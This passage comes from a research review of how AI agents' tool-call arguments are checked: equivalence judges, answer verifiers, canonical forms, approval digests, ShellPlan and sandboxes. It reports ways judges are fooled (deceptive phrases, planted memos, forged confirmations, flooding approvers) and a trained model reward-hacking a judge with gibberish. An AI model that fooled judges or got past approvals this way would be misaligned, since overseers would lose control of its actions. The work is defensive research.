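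On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace, the four other routes together had a gap of 23 to 36 points for every judge. Missing text explains part of this gap, but there was also a gap when nothing was missing. FC-RewardBench consists of single requests with no earlier calls, and the judges could see each default in the tool's description. They still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than visible values.

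Reformatted values matter most for a check "up to formatting", but the paper and its appendices include them only in combined figures, without giving their gap or number separately. On FC-RewardBench, 793 of the 1,719 correct values were visible and 185 were defaults. The remaining 741 were either reformatted or had no source.

The published acceptance rates allow a rough estimate for these 741 values. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest judge, accepted 80% of the 1,719 values, or about 1,375. About 687 of the accepted values were visible and 93 were defaults, so it must have accepted about 595 of the 741, or 80%, compared with 87% of the visible values. For three other judges, the same calculation gives a rate between 5 points below and 3 points above their rate for visible values. Reformatting alone therefore probably led these judges to reject few correct values, unless the values with no source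 masked a larger effect.

The "no source" route also contains some conversions, because the matching rules are simple. They don't convert times, for instance, so "17:00" would probably count as having no source when the user wrote "5 in the afternoon". On FinTrace, correct values with no source had a gap of 23 to 32 points. Some of that caution was reasonable, since only 45% of all proposed values on this route were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones.

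All these gaps measure false rejections, so measuring false acceptances requires a different test. A guard with a large gap would annoy its users but could still meet the safety condition.

### Judges follow the text they can see

Ma and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a judge separates correct values from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability, in percent, that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct value a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 100 and one that guesses gets 50. A judge below 50 tends to score wrong values higher than correct ones.

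In each of 257 requests, the team moved one value from the user's words into the result of an earlier tool call. This result listed eight entries, and the rewritten request described the correct one. The judge received only the first 1,000 characters of the list. The correct entry came second in one version, where the judge could read it, and last in the other, past the cutoff. A wrong value came first in both versions.

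The four judges in this test scored between 92 and 100 when they could see the correct entry, and between 40 and 49 when it was hidden. Scores were even lower, between 27 and 40, when the hidden correct value was compared only with the wrong value at the top. The judges favoured the value they could see rather than treating both as doubtful. Three of them were also tested with the complete list, and their scores returned to between 98 and 100.

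A guard can easily create the same conditions. Ma and colleagues shortened old results because agents in real use do this too. For example, OpenAI's software for building agents includes a function that trims long tool outputs from earlier turns.

Another test used 59 wrong values from ComplexFuncBench that appeared in text the judges hadn't received. The team then gave each judge short excerpts from around each place where the proposed value appeared. These excerpts contain the value whether it is right or wrong, so finding it there is no evidence that it is right. Three judges still accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 values, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted two.

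That is encouraging for larger models, and the leading commercial language models, none of which the team tested, might do even better. But Qwen3.8-27B also preferred the visible wrong value when the correct one was hidden, so its size didn't protect it in every case. This is a risk for guards like Agent-Sentry that show a judge an excerpt from the source of a value, because an excerpt from an attacker's file will match the attacker's value.

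### Deriving the expected value separately

Because the judges follow a reference, Ma and colleagues gave them a better one. In their method, DeRef, a separate model reads the whole history and the tool's schema but not the proposed value. It writes down what the value should be and why. For the dentist's appointment, it might write that the date should be "2026-03-05" because the user asked for 5 March 2026. The judge reads this note along with its usual input before scoring the agent's value.

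In the test with the hidden entry, DeRef raised the four judges' scores to between 98.4 and 99.6. It also raised scores on all three ordinary benchmarks, by 1 to 22 points. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 79 to 95 with DeRef, but only to 85 when the model was given the full history without a note. Writing a note took between two and seven seconds on average.

The model that writes the note is more likely to name a wrong value as the expected one if it can see the proposed value. When it could, it made this mistake for 6.6% of the wrong values on ComplexFuncBench, up from 1.1% when the proposed value was hidden. In eight of ten such mistakes sampled from all three benchmarks, the wrong value was very close to the correct one, such as a date one day off or a longitude with fewer digits. A person might also overlook these differences, but the wrong date would still make a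 calendar tool book the wrong day.

Even with DeRef, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 8.6% of the wrong values on ComplexFuncBench and 13.0% on FC-RewardBench with a score threshold of 0.5. These were ordinary mistakes by real models, not values chosen to fool a judge.

A wrong note can also overturn a correct verdict. In one example, a user asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, so the correct value is "17:00", and a model has proposed "15:00". Qwen3.8-27B gave these scores:

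| Input | Score for "17:00" | Score for "15:00" |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Note naming 17:00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Same note, altered to name 15:00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The team chose this example from 12 cases in which all four judges reversed both verdicts, so it isn't typical. The conversion is easy, though, and without the note the judge preferred the wrong time. Across the two benchmarks with real mistakes, altered notes made the judges accept wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

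Ma and colleagues warn that a tool result written to mislead the note-writing model could have the same effect, since the model reads everything, including any text an attacker has planted. They didn't test this, so their results concern only honest errors. They recommend that a person, or a check that doesn't rely on the judge, decide high-stakes calls.

### Graders of mathematical answers

Researchers have studied equivalence judges most closely in mathematics. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, so a program called a verifier must check millions of answers against reference answers, for example whether "0.5" matches "1/2". Unlike a guard, a verifier nearly always has a complete reference answer, though that answer is sometimes wrong.

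#### What rules get wrong

Verifiers written in ordinary code err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on answers from a strong model of the time. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of the correct answers. A rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example. Trivial differences in notation also cause rejections. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a verifier rejected because of spaces around an equals sign or a missing plus sign before infinity.

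The problem is worse outside mathematics, where answers are more varied. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two verifiers on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini had marked correct. A rule-based verifier accepted 22.2% of them, and a model trained to verify answers accepted 78.7%.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports a more exact test, which rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning. Any rejection is therefore an error, and no person or model has to judge it. Four rule-based verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one of them, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Two settings of the same software library gave different verdicts on half of the pairs.

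Xin also found a false acceptance in code. One verifier allowed a small relative error, so it accepted a candidate c for a reference r if

|c − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

For a reference of 10,000, the allowed error is 1. The verifier rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. In a payment check, the same rule would let an agent overpay a bill of €1,000,000 by €100.

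#### What models get wrong

Language models can recognize more of the correct answers than rule-based checkers do, but they also accept more wrong ones. Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose models the answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. The models accepted 49% to 59% of the correct ones, but 16% to 34% of all the answers they accepted were wrong. The best model trained for verification accepted 86% of the correct ones, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

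The clearest comparison of both errors is in Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. It includes results from Cai and colleagues on a standard set of mathematics problems, and from El Mansouri and colleagues on deliberately corrupted answers:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (Cai and colleagues) | 10.4% | 0% |
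| Language model (Cai and colleagues) | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B, a scoring model (El Mansouri and colleagues) | 39.2% | 2.0% |

In the results from Cai and colleagues, the language model did worse on both counts. AceMath-7B tended to be strict, so language models aren't always lenient. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split on about 4,000 science and mathematics questions. Models trained as verifiers missed valid variants, while general-purpose models accepted more variants but were more likely to accept wrong answers.

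Some apparent false acceptances by language models are errors in the rules they are compared with. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared strict rules with a small language model on 400 answers. They disagreed on 59, and in every case the model accepted an answer that the rules rejected. A comparison with stronger models showed that the rules were wrong in most of these cases. Studies that treat rules as ground truth will therefore overstate how lenient language models are.

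The difficulty of the match matters at least as much as the type of verifier. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 judged 70,431 answers to questions whose correct answer was a whole number. It disagreed with a rule-based verifier on fewer than 1% of them, being more lenient on 0.50% and stricter on 0.19%.

GPT-5 did far worse on a test in *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which rewrote scientific answers in equivalent but less obvious forms, for example by factoring a formula. It scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. The paper doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Its test also favoured examples on which models disagreed, so the score is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 judges everyday answers. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model.

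Most tool arguments are more like whole numbers than factored formulas. The prompt can still change accuracy substantially. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their prompt with one from another project, one general-purpose model's accuracy on the same questions fell from 88.7% to 75.4%.

Good results in grading may not carry over to tools, because values that are equivalent as answers may not be equivalent as tool arguments. The experts who labelled the answers for *VerifyBench* treated the difference between "a" and "A" as superficial, which makes sense for a multiple-choice question. A judge that applied the same rule to file names on Linux would treat different files as the same.

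### Answers meant to fool the judge

The error rates so far come from honest mistakes or from neutral rewriting. Huang and colleagues also tried to fool the judges, using 471 problems and 13 kinds of deceptive text, none of which contained a correct answer. Some were meaningless and others simply asserted that the answer was right. The success rate depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Highest success rate among six representative kinds |
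|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 1.1% |

The small xVerify model learned to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this helped, because deceptive text can steer the reasoning. Larger general-purpose models were usually safer.

Even the good result for Qwen2.5-72B may be fragile. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, tested models with single symbols and stock phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. The two studies probably differ because they used different phrases and prompts, so a good result on one test of this kind may not carry over to another.

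Such an attack can also arise without anyone planning it. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used a judge of this type to reward a model during training. After about 450 rounds, the rewards rose sharply, while the answers got worse according to a separate grader. The model had learned to reply with a single symbol or gibberish, which the judge accepted.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a judge's errors are random or systematic matters more than how often they occur. Nobody can learn to cause a random error, because it doesn't depend on the answer. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format, so anyone who discovers that property can cause the error again. For example, a judge makes a systematic error if it always overlooks the same difference in how two values are written.

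Attempts to fix these judges have only partly worked. In one case the survey describes, retraining a judge on the phrases that had fooled it sharply reduced false acceptances, but a new search then found other phrases that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time. Using several judges adds less protection than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one of the surveyed studies, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

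These success rates don't transfer directly to tool arguments. Gibberish can earn a reward in training, but a calendar tool would reject it as a date. To exploit an argument check, an attacker needs a value that the judge accepts and the tool will act on. Such values are harder to find for dates and amounts, which follow a strict format, than for file names, addresses and free text.

### The missing test

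None of these studies tests an equivalence judge on the historical bug classes, such as encoded characters in a path, several names for one file, or numbers whose meaning depends on a country's conventions. Ma and colleagues studied the closest subject, judges of tool arguments, but the wrong values in their tests were unintentional errors, and they didn't report results for reformatted values separately. Xin's method is the closest to what such a test would use, but it was tested only on ordinary code.

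Xin's approach would suit such a test because the correct answers in that study are determined mathematically, without relying on anyone's opinion of what is equivalent. For tool arguments, running the tool on both values could show whether they are equivalent, though the results would apply only to that tool and its settings.

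## What design removes the mismatch, and what does it cost?

However accurate the judge is, the tool still interprets the agent's value separately. The mismatch disappears only if the tool acts on the same representation that passed the check, which was not the case in IIS or ruby-saml. A system can do this by converting the value to canonical form, checking that form and sending only that form to the tool. It can also send the reference value once the check has accepted a match, or tie each approval to a fingerprint of one complete call.

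### Sending the form that passed

Canonicalization removes the mismatch only if the system discards the original. HTTP-Normalizer did that with web requests, but in Liu and colleagues' CARE, the shell still runs the original command.

For the dentist's appointment, the agent might propose "5 March 2026". Code parses this into a year, a month and a day, writes "2026-03-05" and compares that with the date stored from the user's request. If they match, the calendar tool receives "2026-03-05" instead of the agent's text.

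Suppose the agent writes "05/03/26" instead, and the code reads the month first. It gets 3 May, finds no match and blocks a correct call. This is a nuisance, but the code can't let through a date the user didn't approve, because it sends the same value it compared. In symbols, the check accepts c when K(c) = K(r) and then sends K(c), so the tool receives K(r) even if K parses the agent's text incorrectly.

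This also works for rules that have no reference value, such as a spending limit of €100. Code can parse "1.500" into a number, compare the number with the limit and send it to the tool in a fixed notation. If the code parses the text as one and a half, the tool pays €1.50, which may be the wrong amount but is within the limit. A tool with German settings would have interpreted the original text as €1,500.

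The canonical form must have only one meaning for the tool, so "2026-03-05" is suitable for a tool that takes ISO dates and "03/05/26" is not. Nothing may change the value after the check. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a design that canonicalizes calls before the check, for agents that run permanently on a user's computer. The system first fills in default values, replaces aliases and validates the call against the tool's schema. Two calls that differ only in omitted defaults or aliases therefore reach the check as the same bytes.

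A canonical form can still treat different values as the same. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway called ASU, which asks for approval before an agent makes risky calls. ASU converts email addresses to lower case and uses the converted address for both the approval and the message. This removes the mismatch between the check and the tool, but on a mail host where "Smith" and "smith" are different people, the message could still reach the wrong person.

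### Sending the approved value

An equivalence judge can handle phrases that code can't parse. Its mistakes do less harm if the judge only selects an approved value and the system sends that value instead of the agent's version.

Suppose a user wants to see the dentist on 5 March and the optician on 3 May, and the system has stored both dates in ISO format. The calendar tool accepts ISO dates, but it also accepts dates with slashes, which it reads month first. The agent now proposes a date for the dentist:

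| Agent's text | Judge's decision | Date booked if the system sends the agent's text | Date booked if it sends the approved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "05/03/26", meaning 5 March | Same as 5 March | 3 May | 5 March |
| "05/03/26", meaning 5 March | Same as 3 May | 3 May | 3 May |
| "06/03/26", meaning 6 March | Same as 5 March | 3 June | 5 March |

In the first row, the judge is right, but if the agent's text is sent, the tool interprets it differently and books the wrong day. In the second, the judge confuses the two appointments, so the dentist's visit is booked for the optician's date, which is wrong but is still a date the user approved. In the third, the judge misses a one-day difference, but the user still gets the right appointment.

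No mistake by the judge can put an unapproved date in the calendar. The safety condition required T(c) = T(r) whenever the judge accepted a match. The tool now receives r itself, so the condition holds automatically.

The harm a wrong selection can do depends on which values are on the list. If the list contains every payee the user has ever approved, a judge that selects the wrong one can send the rent to the plumber. A separate list for each task would leave fewer values to mix up, and the list for the dentist task would contain only one date.

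One drawback of this method is that the system needs the approved value in the tool's format beforehand, which it may not have for an account number that appears only in a bill. Replacing the agent's value can also overwrite a sensible correction. If the dentist is closed on 5 March and the agent has arranged 6 March, the calendar will still show 5 March. The system should at least tell the agent which value it sent.

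#### Letting the agent choose without writing

If the system already has a list of approved values, the agent can pass a label instead of writing the value, and trusted code can replace the label with the stored value. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' calls, takes the arguments of an approved call from fixed values or from labels whose contents can't change.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) also uses labels to keep private data away from the model. When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway stores the original and returns a reference ID with a short summary of details such as the vendor, amount and due date. The agent can use the ID in later calls, but only a separate program, the executor, can exchange it for the invoice. A judge therefore has no spelling to compare, although the agent can still choose the wrong ID.

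On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, or four out of 629. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The policy permitted the action in all four successful attacks. Three targeted something the attacker had chosen, and the fourth changed the wrong object. Ma and Schmid conclude that the policy needs to tie permissions more closely to particular people and objects.

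A system can also look for an acceptable value after refusing the agent's. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Their program searched for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable and proved that the policy allowed the result. It found such a repair for 88 of 252 calls refused because of an argument value, typically in two milliseconds. Of these 88 repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method.

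The search ran on recorded calls, so no agent received its suggestions, but they seem to have been sensible. In 22 cases the agent had later made the suggested call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. However, an allowed value may not be the one the user wanted.

### Tying an approval to one exact call

There is often a delay between an approval and the action, especially when a person has to approve. Anyone who can change the call during that delay can misuse the approval. To prevent this, a system can compute a digest, which is a hash of the whole call in canonical form:

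h = H(K(call))

The approval applies only to the digest h. Just before making a call, the system recomputes the call's digest and refuses to proceed if it differs from h. Changing a single character of the canonical form gives a different digest, so the match must be exact.

In SecureClaw, sending the invoice works like this:

1. The agent proposes a recipient and the invoice's reference ID.
2. The gateway adds the user's identity, the session and the version of the invoice, writes everything in a fixed form and computes the digest.
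3. A policy engine approves or refuses the request with that digest.
4. The executor, the only program that can reach the mail service, recomputes the digest. It also checks that the approval is recent and unused, then fetches the invoice and sends it.

Ma and Schmid tested the executor with 25 altered, forged or replayed requests and four legitimate ones. It refused all 25 and accepted all four. Their policy check took about 15 milliseconds, far less time than a typical call to a language model.

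According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, did not check the arguments in a confirmation against the original call in the session's history. It also did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent or needed confirmation. An attacker who could insert events into the history could therefore forge a confirmation and run an unauthorized tool. Google rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

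In an audit published in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues found that ADK 2.12.0 resisted all five mismatched confirmations they sent through its normal interface. But anyone able to write to its session database could still change the arguments after approval. The researchers could measure whether the call that ran was the one approved for eight approval mechanisms in agent frameworks. Three always ran the approved call, ADK's did so in part, and the other four allowed a change after approval.

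In ASU, the gateway keeps its own copy of the approved call and runs that copy instead of what the agent sends the second time. If the agent returns with different arguments, the gateway refuses.

Maloyan and Namiot add an expiry time and a single-use number so that one approval can't authorize the same payment twice. Their digest also covers the material that influenced the call, so if a different email leads the agent to propose an identical call, the user has to approve it again. They prove that the check is sound under seven assumptions, including that every relevant action passes through it and that the model can't write to the approval channel. They have built a partial prototype but have not yet deployed or measured the defence.

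#### When the check changes the call

Some checks remove or replace arguments, so the tool must receive the edited object. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied agents that are allowed to know a user's income or age but not to pass it to a particular tool. After a planted memo described such values as required, models copied them into a call in 40 of 90 sessions, despite an instruction restricting their use.

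The monitor compares each argument with the protected values and the rules for that tool and purpose. It can block the call, ask for confirmation, convert a value to a permitted form, remove it, or let it pass. After converting or removing a value, it validates the arguments against the schema again, because the edit may have made the call invalid. It then forwards only the edited arguments. A confirmation applies to the digest of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the confirmation.

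In a small test on recorded calls, the monitor blocked all 12 calls in one set. In another set, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorized ones. The test confirmed that the mechanism works as designed, but didn't measure how often it would catch a violation in daily use.

#### What a digest can't settle

A digest depends on the canonical form of the call. Kodathala and colleagues examined a Microsoft toolkit that writes decimal numbers the way Python does. A program in another language would compute a different digest for three of the five numbers they tried. This mismatch blocks a correct call. Two different calls with the same digest would be dangerous, however. This can happen if a program joins the fields without a separator, because "12" followed by "3" looks like "1" followed by "23". ASU avoids this by keeping the fields apart in a JSON object.

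The approver must also see the call that will run. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent described an email to the user's boss but left out a blind copy to an attacker. The researchers gave the description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. When ASU generated the description from the canonical call, with both recipients in the title, all 15 refused.

Across the tests, descriptions generated this way raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. Even so, an agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. No real people took part, so these figures don't show how carefully a user would read the description.

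Even the right call can have the wrong effect if the situation has changed. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that plans to publish a data snapshot. Before it does, a routine update may change the snapshot's version number, or the snapshot may fail a quality check. Refusing whenever the version has changed would block publication in both cases. They recommend checking the facts that determine whether publication is allowed at the moment of the write. A calendar tool could likewise check that the dentist's slot is still free.

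### One interpretation of a shell command

A shell interprets text in so many ways that converting a command to canonical form is risky. Li's ShellPlan therefore handles a limited part of the language of Bash, a common shell, and runs the commands itself:

1. A compiler turns the text into a plan, which lists the programs to run, their arguments and any files that will receive their output. If the text uses an unsupported feature, ShellPlan stops and asks the user.
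2. ShellPlan checks each program against the user's policy. For 20 common utilities, it also compares the arguments with a positive specification, which lists what is allowed and excludes everything else. For example, one utility reads the first file it is given but writes to the second, so its specification allows only one file name.
3. It fills in anything that depends on the current state of the computer, such as a pattern that matches several file names, and checks the arguments again.
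4. It starts each program directly with the checked arguments, and no shell reads the original text.

The positive specifications deal with the harmful arguments that a better parser alone would miss. With them, ShellPlan stopped every attack in Li's tests.

#### What Li proved

Li's first theorem guarantees a single interpretation. ShellPlan passes no part of a command to a shell. If ShellPlan refuses the command, none of the command runs. If it approves the command, it starts only the programs in the plan, and only after the final check. The exception is a few fixed read-only programs that it uses for checking.

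The second theorem limits the effects of an approved plan. The programs can write only to permitted files, apart from a few known temporary and bookkeeping files, and they can't start other programs unless the user's trusted settings tell them to. This depends on two assumptions:

- The user's settings and the programs installed outside the project folder are trustworthy.
- Each utility behaves as its specification describes.

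The first theorem concerns ShellPlan's own code, while the second also depends on programs that other people wrote. Li tested 1,213 of those programs' options and found no remaining disagreement over whether an option takes the next word as its value, after an earlier round had found nine. A strict design removes a class of errors, but its developers can make others while building it. Two audits of earlier versions found 14 security flaws, and the final version still has one known gap when the policy allows writing.

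The second theorem does not cover programs without a specification. When Li's policy also allowed a program that runs a project's tests, 44 of 398 approved steps had effects that the policy prohibited. All 44 came from the test program, which executes whatever code the project contains.

#### How much work it allows

Li replayed recorded sessions of coding agents to see how much ordinary work ShellPlan would permit. On 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2%). On 12 sessions from the agent OpenHands, it allowed none of 108.

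Every OpenHands command began by moving to the project's folder, and ShellPlan refuses such commands because it doesn't track the current folder. That limitation and the lack of a specification for a line-numbering program accounted for 198 of the 221 refusals across both sets. Both problems look fixable, but a positive specification will always reject useful commands that its author didn't foresee.

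Stronger models handled refusals better, often by rewriting the command. With ShellPlan, the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 60 of 60 to 56 for six frontier models, and from 33 of 40 to 18 for four smaller models.

ShellPlan can also interpret a command differently from Bash. The two agreed exactly in all 343 comparisons from SWE-bench Verified, but one command from another set printed the wrong text because part of it didn't receive its input. Nothing unapproved ran, so the user got a wrong result but no security breach, as with the dentist's appointment on the optician's date.

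### Strict schemas and sandboxes

Tool designers can avoid much of this work by asking for less free-form text. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that accepts a request for an action as either any shell command or a structured record. The record contains an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and arguments of set types, so the system can decide on the request without parsing shell syntax.

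ASU applies similar rules to tool calls. A tool's schema lists every permitted argument and its type, and the gateway rejects any argument that isn't on the list. A call may contain only one amount and one currency, so the approver and the payment tool can't use different ones. A calendar tool could require the year, month and day as three separate whole numbers, so the day and month would not be confused.

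Someone has to write and maintain these schemas. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules, or 583 lines of Lean, for 43 tools in three customer-service domains. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. For another benchmark, they reviewed descriptions of 199 tools and let agents read records but not change them. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because of the read-only setting. In the telecom domain, where few tasks required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

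Even the strictest schema shows only that a call is valid, not that it is authorized, as Dong and colleagues point out.

A sandbox acts on the actual file operation, so disguising a command doesn't help an attacker, but the sandbox's rules are coarse. Li tested a sandbox that let an agent change files in its project but not elsewhere. None of 968 attack commands changed a file outside the project. But in another test, the sandbox permitted all 20 unwanted changes to ordinary project files, as its settings required. It would also permit a wrong calendar booking if the agent had access to the calendar.

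Maloyan and Namiot consider a sandbox mandatory around their check, because an add-on could otherwise bypass the check. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls, makes the general point that a system "cannot protect a path it does not mediate". Li found such a path in one coding agent. The agent's startup routine ran a command from the project's settings before the model's first turn, outside both the check and the sandbox.

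### Where a judge is still needed

Dates, amounts and file paths have canonical forms, but email bodies, search queries and instructions to other agents don't. Two messages can mean the same thing to one reader and different things to another, and there is no agreed procedure for converting one into the other. A digest still ensures that the tool sends the approved text, but a person or a language model has to read the text to decide whether to approve it.

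Dong and colleagues' monitor shows why rules are not enough here. It recognizes a protected income of $175,000 and conversions that its developers have registered, such as the "premium" customer category for that income, but not an arbitrary paraphrase such as "earns well into six figures". A judge might catch the paraphrase, but if it doesn't, the text goes out, because there is no approved value to replace it.

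How far the harm from a mistake about one argument spreads depends on the other arguments. If code has fixed the recipient of an email, a mistake about the body discloses the information only to that recipient. PACT likewise has separate rules for each argument. Fixing the recipient protects less when the text itself can cause an action, for example when another agent reads it as an instruction.

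A model may also have to produce the reference value. For example, a user who asks on Monday, 2 March 2026, for an appointment "next Thursday" could mean 5 March or 12 March. If the model chooses the wrong date, every design described here will pass it on unchanged. The user may notice the mistake if the approval request shows the full date.

Consent poses the same problem. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact call and accepts it only once, but its proofs don't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

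No list of approved values can limit the model's errors at this stage, because the model is creating that list. A system can keep attackers' text away from the model, as Li and colleagues' ToolFence does, but the model can still misunderstand the user.
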